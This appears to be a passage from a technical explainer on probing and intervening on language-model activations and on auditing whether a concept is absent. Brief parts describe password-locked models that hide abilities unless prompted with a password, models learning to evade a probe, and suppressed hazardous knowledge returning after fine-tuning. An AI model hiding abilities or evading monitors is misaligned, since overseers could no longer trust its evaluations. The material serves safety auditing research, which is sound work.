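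The researchers tried every other starting value on each problem, which gave 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, moving the activation around the ring had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's output score (logit) was on average 2.58 higher than the old one's, a gap that makes the new answer about 13 times as likely.

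Moving the ring also usually had more effect than swapping all five principal components. This comparison is less informative because the researchers averaged the rest of the activation when they moved the ring but left it unchanged when they swapped the components. Their main comparisons did not include random planes.

They also repeated the test with the plane that their unlabelled search had found at layer 8 of Mistral. The new answer led the old one by 2.01, slightly less than with the fitted probe. But the plane from the search was more reliable in neighbouring layers. At layer 6 it gave the new answer a lead of 2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 left the two answers almost level.

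Finally, they moved activations to points inside and outside the ring, at up to twice its radius. Mistral's answers suggested that it reads the starting day from the point's angle around the ring. Together, these results are good evidence that Mistral and Llama take the starting day from the ring, but the results don't show how the models then add the number of days.

### Learning the subspace by intervention

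A circular probe can find only a circle. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for any subspace that passes the swap test. It has four steps:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, and choose one of its variables, such as the starting month.
2. Take pairs of prompts and work out what the algorithm would answer to the first prompt if this variable had its value from the second.
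3. Swap a k-dimensional subspace between the two runs, compare the model's output with the algorithm's answer, and adjust the subspace to reduce the error. The model's own weights stay fixed.
4. Test the subspace on new pairs. The share of outputs that match the algorithm is the interchange intervention accuracy.

For example, if the subspace holds the starting month, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

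In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B. They trained separate subspaces for months, weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums such as 6 + 8. The best subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for the other two tasks. These were the largest sizes they tried, so the results don't show how many dimensions the variables need.

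In the three calendar and clock tasks, both the starting value and the number to add were present at the last token of the prompt just before the perceptron of layer 18. Swapping either one at that point changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after the perceptron, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping a subspace for the answer had begun to change the output as predicted. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in that perceptron.

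If the model did this by rotating round the weekday or month ring, we would expect to find a ring for the answer in the same place as the ring for the starting value. The researchers found the starting value's ring at its own token throughout the network, but they couldn't reliably find a ring for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

They then swapped activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums, using a subspace that covered the answers to both. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February, because the sum is 14 and the 14th month, counting past December, is February. These swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

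The reverse swap gave clearer evidence. Copying from "six months after August" into a sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both lead to March and would be the same point on a ring of twelve months. When the model got a question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. So the model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum into a month.

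The model does use rings to add, but those rings represent numbers. On a ring with period T, the number n sits at the angle 2πn/T. The numbers 14 and 24 share a position on a ring with period 10 but not on one with period 20, so several rings together can identify a number. Feucht and colleagues found rings with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Using probes trained only on ordinary sums, they could steer the model's answers to calendar questions, but they had to make the rings ten times their usual size. This suggests the rings they changed may not fully control the answer.

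Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of the perceptron at layer 18, do most of the addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that perceptron reduced it only to 86%.

These findings are compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the starting day at its own token, mostly before the model combined it with the number of days. The model can read the starting day from the ring even if it then converts the day to a number. But the findings count against the suggestion by Engels and colleagues that the rings are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The evidence for base-10 addition comes from one model and from questions that count forwards, so Mistral might work differently.

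### A continuous ring or seven points

A ring includes positions between Monday and Tuesday, but a model might not use them. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the ring might represent time continuously.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the positions between days by moving through them. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 28 of 32 for each possible answer to a set of weekday questions. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and moved from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

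Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and words unrelated to weekdays sometimes became more likely than any day. The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far each route's outputs were from this fitted curve. For weekdays, the average distance was 0.34 for the curved route and 0.93 for the straight one. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the distance was about 2.8 times as large for the straight route.

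The researchers also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path through the model's normal outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the curve fairly closely, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This is good evidence that following the curve controls the output better than cutting across it. However, the researchers drew the curve between the seven averages themselves, so the result doesn't show that the model normally produces activations there.

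Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, Not a Ring* that the weekday ring is better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. They moved the weekday token's activation around the ring at layer 2, which leaves the model many more layers to process the change. Equal steps had very unequal effects on the output, which changed little near each day and quickly between days.

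They also measured sensitivity at each position, meaning how much a tiny change in the layer-2 activation alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier research had found that activations from ordinary inputs tend to lie where sensitivity is low. On the ring, sensitivity was lowest at the seven days. These low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from each day, forming the spokes in the paper's title.

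The size of this pattern depends on the direction of change. In Llama, sensitivity to changes along the ring was 3.71 times as high between days as at them, but sensitivity to changes in all directions combined was only 1.12 times as high. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the ratios were 1.34 and 1.01. Excluding the weekday names' scores weakened the pattern in Llama's output but didn't remove it. The researchers acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces, so they also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days.

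**Time of day.** In sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", earlier and later times shifted Llama's activation towards the neighbouring days, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Most of the information about the hour lay along an axis almost perpendicular to the ring's plane.

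An intervention showed that the small shifts along the ring barely affect the model's estimate of the time. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the direction from "early" to "late", after removing that direction's component along the ring, changed the prediction by 1.8 hours in one direction and 1.1 in the other. Moving it the same distance in a random direction changed the prediction by less than 0.03 hours.

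A point between Monday and Wednesday might represent uncertainty about which day is correct. The researchers tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, activations moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre of the ring along one day's spoke. When the other day was more likely, most activations lay along that day's spoke. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

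**Natural text.** The researchers also collected 49,678 web passages, each ending in the name of a weekday, and analysed 32,799 of them. The activations for each day at first seemed widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius. The researchers then replaced the final day in each passage with each of the other six, and found that the passage shifted all seven activations together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius and left seven clear clusters.

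The natural-text test is weaker evidence than the intervention on time, because every activation comes from a token that names a specific day. Text that implies a time without naming a day might give a different result.

The difference between the smooth and staircase results seems to come mainly from where the researchers intervened. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activation that was about to produce the answer, with few layers left to process the change. When Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of questions but intervened on the weekday token at layer 2, the staircase returned. The starting day is better described as seven states. These states still occupy a two-dimensional plane, because they lie on a circle. The result may not apply to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour or brightness.

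### When a swap uses a dormant pathway

A successful swap can also mislead researchers about where a model stores a concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a tiny network. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is always x. The first number has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the output normally comes only from the third.

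Now suppose we swap the direction halfway between the first two axes, copying from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first number supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the swap moved part of it into the second number, which the network never normally uses. The researchers call the first axis disconnected and the second dormant. An output of 5 therefore does not show that the network stores its input along the swapped direction.

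This can easily happen in a transformer's perceptrons. In GPT-2 Small, each perceptron has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the running total, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on the output. The researchers tested the perceptron at layer 8 with sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after a phrase like "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for whether the correct name comes first or second. Earlier work had found that this perceptron contributes little to the task.

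The table compares this perceptron with the residual stream after the same layer. The first measure is the percentage by which a swap reduces the correct name's score advantage over the wrong name. Above 100%, the model gives the wrong name a higher score on average, which is the intended effect.

| What was swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Whole perceptron activation | −8% | 0.0% |
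| Direction found in the perceptron | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the perceptron, the single direction had a much larger effect than the whole activation, and most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part. In the residual stream, the direction still worked after they removed its disconnected part, which they had to approximate by checking which directions three relevant attention heads read. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because all the information at a token passes through it, and confirming the result with other tests.

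*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by several developers of distributed alignment search, disputes the word "illusion" and makes two main objections. The first is that the test would also reject the direction that carries the signal in the tiny network. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

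This calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than length one. If we rescale it to length one, as swapping a direction normally requires, the output becomes 5 again. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, so we can't use the test to distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in their example, because rotating the hidden numbers can exchange the roles of the two directions.

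The second objection is that the effect is too small. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, because they routinely see much higher rates, such as 85% in one study of reasoning. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a single part can matter without changing the answer by itself.

Even if 46.7% is a meaningful effect, the case against the perceptron direction seems strong. The researchers replaced the perceptron's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even larger effect. A perceptron with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful swap in a perceptron can't by itself show that the perceptron learned the concept in training.

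### Non-linear maps that can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search swaps values in a flat subspace. To find curved or more complicated encodings, researchers could first transform the activation with a reversible neural network, swap some of the resulting numbers, and transform it back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if this transformation is unrestricted, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task.

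The proof relies on the fact that different inputs produce different activations. A complicated enough transformation can therefore identify the inputs involved in a swap, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The proof also assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output
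- the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order
- the network already solves the task.

In practice, a match was possible even when the last assumption failed. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task like the one about Mary and John. With a non-linear transformation, they matched an algorithm for the task to untrained models with 100% accuracy. They also matched it to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

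The theorem doesn't guarantee that a transformation learned from some examples will work on others. But these accuracies come from held-out examples, so testing on new examples doesn't always expose a meaningless match. A better safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, as researchers do with probes. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is little evidence of what the model has learned.

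Restricting the search to flat subspaces still allows for many non-linear encodings. In BlueDot's puzzle, the distance from the centre of a plane shows whether a text mentions a country. No linear probe can read this distance, but swapping the whole plane copies it along with everything else in the plane. Swapping a flat subspace is less useful for the onion encoding in recurrent networks, where all the positions in the sequence share the same directions and no subspace holds only the symbol at one position.

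### Use, readability and failed swaps

A model can stop using an encoding that remains readable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ring that encodes the starting day is readable at that day's token throughout the network. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation round the ring, the answer changed correctly about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but by layer 22 it never did. By then the model had copied the starting day to the last token, so changing it at the original token had no effect.

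| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Moving the starting day round the ring in early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changes the answer | The models use the ring to identify the day |
| GPT-2 has the rings but fails the calendar tasks | The rings are readable, with no evidence of use |
| Months and ordinary sums share a subspace in Llama 3.1 8B, and swaps between them work | The model uses a number to calculate the month |
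| Time of day slightly shifts activations along the ring, but steering along it doesn't change the predicted hour | A readable shift, with no sign of use for predicting the hour |
| Swapping one direction in GPT-2's perceptron weakens the preference for the correct name, but swapping the whole perceptron activation doesn't | The direction can affect the output, but the model probably doesn't use it |

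A swap that has no effect is weaker evidence than one that works, because the model may have other copies of the concept. Some copies may always be active, like the second plane in the example with Monday and Friday. Makelov and colleagues point out that normally inactive components can also take over when researchers change a subspace. Averaging the rest of the activation removes other copies at the same token, but not copies at other tokens or components that take over in later layers.

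The change may also be too small. The model's output hardly responds to small movements along the ring near a weekday's point, so a slight push could fail even though a swap with another day would succeed.

Replacing the whole activation at the same layer and token helps separate these explanations. If this changes the answer but swapping the subspace doesn't, the model is probably using information outside the subspace. If neither has an effect, the model may have already copied the concept to another token, and researchers need to intervene in earlier layers or on several tokens at once.

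## What a failed search can and cannot show

When every probe scores near chance and swapping activations changes nothing, either the model lacks the concept or the search missed it. A probe that distinguishes two groups of new examples shows that their activations differ. Failure is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the probe was to succeed if the model had the concept.

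### Why a failed probe doesn't prove absence

*What Lies Beyond Perception* states this asymmetry formally. The argument assumes that a probe's output depends only on the activation it reads, and that most probes give the same output for many different activations. If φ(s) is the activation that input s produces and p is the probe, then φ(s₁) and φ(s₂) must differ whenever p(φ(s₁)) and p(φ(s₂)) differ. But when the two outputs are equal, the activations may still differ in a way that does not affect the probe's output.

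A linear probe in a 4,096-dimensional space measures activations along one direction, so its score stays the same when an activation moves along any of the 4,095 perpendicular directions.

A failed search does show that a concept is absent if the probe loses no information, meaning that it gives a different output for every activation the model can produce. The simplest such probe outputs the activation itself. If two inputs have identical activations at some point, nothing computed from those activations alone can distinguish the inputs. In ordinary language models, an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The word "bank" therefore has the same activation in "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank was muddy after the flood", so that activation can't encode which kind of bank the sentence is about, though activations a few tokens later can.

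Beyond such cases, this standard of absence is too strict to be useful. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different activations at the last token, so by this standard a language model draws nearly every distinction between prompts. *What Lies Beyond Perception* accepts a similar consequence in its framework, where a system that can copy its prompt distinguishes every prompt from every other, regardless of what it understands.

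One can object that researchers rarely need to show absence in this absolute sense. They can make a bounded claim that names the probes and the inputs, and some such claims are provable. LEACE, for example, guarantees one for linear probes on the data used to fit it. The theory allows for claims about a narrower set of inputs, but it treats every distinction as all or nothing and leaves open how its results extend to noisy or partial ones. A bounded claim can specify how well a probe must perform for the distinction to matter.

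This objection seems right. The argument rules out inferring "the model doesn't make this distinction" from "this probe found nothing", but we can still make a claim limited to stated probes and inputs. Someone summarising the result may leave out those limits, as happened with the compressed model Cloe.

The same theory explains why many failed searches can provide little more evidence than one. An extra probe adds to what a set of probes can distinguish only if it separates a pair of inputs that none of the others does. Ten training runs of the same linear probe will mostly find similar directions, so their failures aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. A model trained against a particular probe can also learn to evade it, so that probe's later failures are weak evidence about whether the concept is there.

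### Five ways to miss a concept

A search can miss a concept for several reasons, and most of them leave a recognisable symptom.

| Cause | Symptom |
|---|---|
| The encoding has a shape the probe can't fit | The probe does badly even on its training examples, although there are far more of them than dimensions |
| The probe reads the wrong layer or token | The score jumps when the probe moves to another layer or token |
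| The inputs don't call up the concept | The score rises when the prompt makes the concept relevant |
| There are too few examples | The probe is nearly perfect on its training examples and near chance on new ones, and improves as examples are added |
| The information is spread over many tokens | No single token gives a score much above chance, but a probe that combines them does better |

The training score helps distinguish the first cause from the fourth. Given enough training examples, a linear probe on BlueDot's "country" property would fail even on those examples. But when there are fewer examples than dimensions, a perfect training score doesn't rule out the wrong shape, so the researcher first has to add examples or reduce the number of dimensions.

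The third cause, searching with too narrow a range of inputs, is easy to overlook. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, one dictionary feature responds when a programmer misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt". It responds in Python, C and Scheme, and also to other mistakes in code, such as dividing by zero. But it doesn't respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence. A search for a concept of errors that used only English typos would have missed this feature.

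A model may also compute a property only when something in the prompt, such as a question, makes it relevant. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a question placed after a passage can't change the passage's activations. A researcher should therefore put the question before the passage or read the activations at tokens after the question.

Information spread over many tokens can be hard to detect from any one of them. Suppose each of 100 tokens carries an independent hint about a text's topic that is right 55% of the time. A probe on one token would look almost useless, but a majority vote over all 100 would be right about 84% of the time. Averaging the activations would help here, but it can hide a concept that depends on how two tokens relate. Say a model encodes singular as +1 and plural as −1 along one direction, for both the subject and the verb.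 The average is +1 or −1 when the two words agree and 0 when they don't, so a linear probe on the average can't separate agreement from disagreement.

These symptoms appear only if the researcher tries a method that works better. When every probe in the set has the wrong form, all the scores stay near chance, as they would if the concept were absent. The recurrent networks that stored symbols by magnitude gave this result until researchers built a probe for that encoding.

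### Missing dictionary features

Failing to find a feature for a concept in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept than failing to detect it with a good probe. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in a dictionary of 34 million entries, of which about 12 million were in use.

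Part of the gap may come from how they searched. For each concept, they took the five most active features on the last token of a short prompt, had a language model describe what each one responds to, and asked a person whether any of the descriptions specifically matched the concept. This procedure would miss a feature that ranked sixth, or one with a vague description.

At this detection rate, a miss is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a borough. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model does or doesn't represent some borough. If the search finds 60% of the boroughs that the model represents and never reports one that the model doesn't represent, a miss lowers the probability that the model represents the borough only from 50% to 29%. With a method that finds 95% of them, a miss would lower it to about 5%.

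Dictionaries are also more likely to miss rarer concepts. The researchers checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in three dictionaries of different sizes. In each, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use. The rare concepts that dictionaries miss may include some of those that matter most for safety.

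A concept without its own feature can still be present in the dictionary's reconstruction, because several broader features can identify it together. A feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to pick out New York City.

Dictionaries also leave part of every activation unexplained, called the error. If a concept has its own direction but no feature in the dictionary, its contribution goes into the error whenever the concept is present, and a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates should be able to predict much of that contribution. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore fits a linear map from the activation to the error and treats what the map can't predict as a separate, non-linear part.

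In tests on a dictionary of about 16,000 features for one of Google's Gemma models, new SAEs trained on the non-linear part reconstructed their input less well and learned less interpretable features than those trained on the linear part. The size of the non-linear part was also harder to predict from the activation. The paper suggests that the non-linear part may contain fewer features the dictionary hasn't learned. If so, concepts missing from a dictionary are more likely to be in the linear part. A linear probe trained on the whole activation could still detect them there, since it doesn't depend on which features the dictionary learned.

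Direct comparisons also favour ordinary probes for testing a known concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on only those. They then tested whether adding these SAE probes to five ordinary kinds would help a researcher who trains several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data.

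SAE probes didn't help on average. With up to 1,024 training examples, this researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues also found no average gain with as few as two examples or with very unequal classes, although they had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions. SAE probes were no better when some training labels were wrong, and they often generalised worse than logistic regression when the test inputs changed, for example to another language. They did score higher on some individual tasks, as dictionary outputs later did for classifying images with DINOv3.

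A researcher who has labels and finds no dictionary feature should therefore still train an ordinary probe before drawing any conclusion.

### Restoring concepts that image models no longer draw

Researchers can also test whether a model still encodes an erased concept by trying to bring it back. Text-to-image diffusion models turn random noise into a picture over many steps, guided by a prompt. Developers sometimes want to stop such a model from drawing a particular concept, such as nudity or a copyrighted character. They also call this concept erasure, but here the term usually means changing the model's weights until the concept no longer appears in its pictures. The concept's absence from the pictures doesn't show whether the model has lost the concept or only stopped responding to its name.

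Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, developed a test called SAE-Audit for this question. They applied six erasure methods to the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested 13 concepts: four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 had enough prompts for which the original model drew the concept and the edited model didn't. The test has five steps:

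1. Write pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on a street. Record activations from the original and the edited model.
2. Choose the three of 38 sites in the network where the original model responds most to the concept.
3. Train an SAE at each site on the original model's activations only, so that the erasure can't affect the dictionary.
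4. At each site, select ten features that respond consistently to the concept in the original model and much less in the edited one.
5. Combine the directions of these features, weighted by the original model's average response, into one vector per site. Add these vectors to the edited model's activations while it draws new scenes.

The prompts and weights stayed fixed, and every prompt used the same vectors. As a control, the researchers applied the same weights to randomly chosen features and added the resulting vectors at the same strength. They counted a concept as recovered if an automatic detector found it in at least 20 percentage points more images than with the random vectors and a paired statistical test supported the difference.

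The whole test was run twice, each time with a different rule for choosing the sites. One rule favours sites where the response to the concept is consistent across prompts, and the other favours sites where the response is large relative to the rest of the activation.

| Concepts | Combinations tested | Recovered, consistency rule | Recovered, relative-size rule | Recovered under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
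| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Painters' styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With the relative-size rule, the edited models drew the concept in an average of 68% of images for objects and 66% for nudity, but only 24% for styles and 17% for copyrighted concepts. Random vectors of the same length restored the concept in 5% of images or fewer for every group. All five recovered styles were Seurat's, and some of those images may show pointillism in general rather than Seurat's style.

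Shi and colleagues describe these results as exploratory because they made several choices after seeing some of the test images. They therefore repeated the test for cats and one erasure method on new scenes, with every setting fixed in advance. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the chosen vectors and in none of 48 with random ones. This difference of about 15 percentage points is below their 20-point threshold, although the detector found a cat in only 21 of 48 images from the original model on the same prompts. People shown a sample of the images recognised a cat in 12 of 20 with the chosen vectors and 2 of 20 with random ones. The effect on cats therefore looks real but smaller than the main results suggest.

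The automatic detector can also give high scores to fragments of an object. Some images contained cat fur but no cat, and in many of the bicycle images, repeated frames filled the picture in place of the person the prompt asked for.

Whether a search failed depended heavily on the sites and directions the researchers chose. Changing the rule for choosing sites raised the number of recovered combinations from 22 to 37. For Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, the SAE-based vectors recovered none of the 14 combinations tested. A plain difference of means, added at the sites chosen by the relative-size rule, recovered nine of them, though the pictures had the painter's brushwork but not the composition. For Monet after one of the erasures, the success rate was 88% with the difference of means and zero with the SAE-based vectors. A researcher who had tried only the SAE-based vectors might have concluded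 that these three styles were gone.

In one Van Gogh case, the researchers seem to have chosen the wrong sites. Copying the original model's activations into the three sites at every step did not restore the style, but the style appeared in every test image after they trained a new input token on 25 reference pictures. Shi and colleagues conclude that a failure at one site is "never a certificate that the concept is gone".

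### Why a successful recovery is ambiguous

Recovery doesn't show that the edited model kept the concept either, because the added vectors come from the original model. They might reactivate something that the erasure left in place, or they might supply enough information about cats for the edited model to draw one without having kept any of its own.

An experiment with other prompts shows that the vectors do carry the concept. The researchers added an earlier version of the cat vectors to an edited model as it responded to 40 prompts for a dog. The detector found a cat in 29 of the images, compared with two when nothing was added and three with random vectors. The number of images with a detected dog fell from 32 to 20.

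The weights give some reason to think that much of the original ability survived. Five of the six methods changed only the cross-attention weights, which bring information from the prompt into the picture, and left intact many other layers that presumably help to draw cats. The vectors recovered 35 of 54 combinations for these five methods, but only five of 13 for the sixth, which changed other weights and left cross-attention alone. This fits the idea that the five methods mostly cut the link between a word and its image, though the sixth also differs in other ways.

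A stronger control would be a similar model trained without any pictures of cats. If the vectors made that model draw cats too, recovery would be weak evidence of what an erasure leaves behind. This test would be hard to set up because activations are arranged differently in separately trained networks, so the vectors would have to be translated from one network to the other.

### Suppressed after training or never learned

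Some existing language models can serve as this kind of control. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. They compared the resulting models with one of the same design trained on unfiltered data, both before and after that model was further trained to suppress the same knowledge.

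The suppression method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text produces activations at right angles to those it produced before. This is meant to scramble any information the model encodes linearly. Filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well on ordinary questions about the topic, so the answers alone didn't show which models had never learned the material.

Further training did reveal the suppressed knowledge, which quickly returned when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights, because general Wikipedia articles are very unlikely to have taught it. In the image experiments, by contrast, the added vectors themselves contained the missing concept.

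The researchers also fine-tuned the models on technical text about the removed topic. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps, often sooner. *What Lies Beyond Perception* describes "password-locked" models, which researchers trained to hide an ability by imitating a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Here too, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the models' full ability.

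The amount of training a model needs to relearn a concept can therefore be better evidence of absence than a failed probe, since the researcher doesn't have to guess how the model encodes the concept. But if relearning is quick, it has to be compared with the training needed by a model that never learned the concept, because some concepts are quick to learn from scratch, especially for a model already trained extensively on related subjects. The source of the training signal also matters. In the image study, 200 steps of fine-tuning restored the concept in 61% to 100% of images for each of the five combinations tested, but the original model guided that training, which may have reintroduced the concept.

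Needing a lot of training to recover knowledge doesn't prove that the model lacked it either. The result covers only the training methods and amounts that the researchers tried, and it is only meaningful if the test measures knowledge. On the original version of the biology test, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of four answers, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. An attack on the activations raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice version but not on this second version. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models to guess better rather than uncovering hidden knowledge.

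Even the filtered models lack the topic only in a limited sense. They answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could understand and use information they couldn't recall. The experiments also tested the models' answers rather than their activations. Even if a model has never learned the dangerous facts about viruses, a probe might easily detect that a prompt is about them.

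## Auditing a model for the absence of a concept, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues knew what they had removed from their models' training data. An auditor of a finished model usually has no such record, so they have to infer that a concept is absent from searches that didn't find it. A weak search can miss a concept that is present, so the auditor has to test the search methods as carefully as the model.

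An audit for absence has eight steps.

| Step | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | A definition or threshold chosen to suit the results |
| 2. Build matched inputs and hold out whole families of them | A probe that reads length, format or topic instead of the concept |
| 3. Run positive controls | A search that would have failed whether or not the concept was there |
| 4. Search across layers, positions and kinds of probe | An encoding in a place or shape that a single probe would miss |
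| 5. Search without labels | An encoding that doesn't follow the auditor's labels |
| 6. Intervene | A concept that affects the output although no probe can read it |
| 7. Elicit and retrain | Knowledge that is suppressed or dormant |
| 8. Write the finding | Readers who take a limited result for a general one |

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a 32-layer language model doesn't encode whether a prompt contains evidence that it is a test.

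### Fixing the claim and building the inputs

Before looking at any results, the auditor writes down the terms of the claim, including the definition of the concept and the smallest effect that would matter. The plan also needs three verdicts: present, absent within the stated limits, and inconclusive. Without the third, a search too weak to detect the concept would be reported as a finding of absence.

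Each prompt that contains evidence of a test then needs a closely matched partner that doesn't. Such pairs can easily contain a shortcut. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) described branching routes to the language model Gemma 4 31B and asked it to choose the first move, to test whether the activation just before the answer encodes a place on the route the model didn't choose. Sion first used the end of that route, but in 300 pilot problems it always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have identified it without any information about routes.

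Sion switched to a place halfway along the route, which created another shortcut. Only two places were possible at that depth, so a probe that detected the one on the chosen route could be used to infer the other. A control that used this shortcut was right on 81.8% of pairs of problems, compared with 68.8% for the probe. In the final version, both problems in a pair had the same chosen route and the same place names. Only the roles of two places on the unchosen route changed, so that each led to a reward in one problem and to a dead end in the other.

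A shortcut makes an absent concept look present, so if the auditor can't remove it, the verdict should be inconclusive. *Excess Separability* (2026) applies this rule when testing whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. The only positive result came from comparing older and newer questions, but a classifier with no access to the model scored 0.856 on the same comparison, so the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

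The pairs should come from many families, such as exam questions, coding tasks and role-play, and some families should appear only in the final test. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that more data of the same kind stops improving a probe after a certain point, while new kinds of data keep helping. A hundred families of 50 pairs each are therefore probably more useful than five families of 1,000.

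### Positive controls

Sion's final experiment shows why a null result needs a positive control. The probe had to tell which of the two places on the unchosen route led to a reward. In the first run it was right 47.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. As a positive control, a similar probe had to pick out a place on the chosen route from twelve candidates. This should have been easy, but the probe was right only 39.9% of the time. Sion had required 80% on this control in advance, and so classed the main result as inconclusive.

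Sion then collected more data and chose the layer where the control worked best, which raised the control's score to 88.6%. The probe for the unchosen route scored 52.1%, and Sion reported that the information was "not detected". The main scores from the two runs are equally close to chance, but the first provides almost no evidence that the information is absent.

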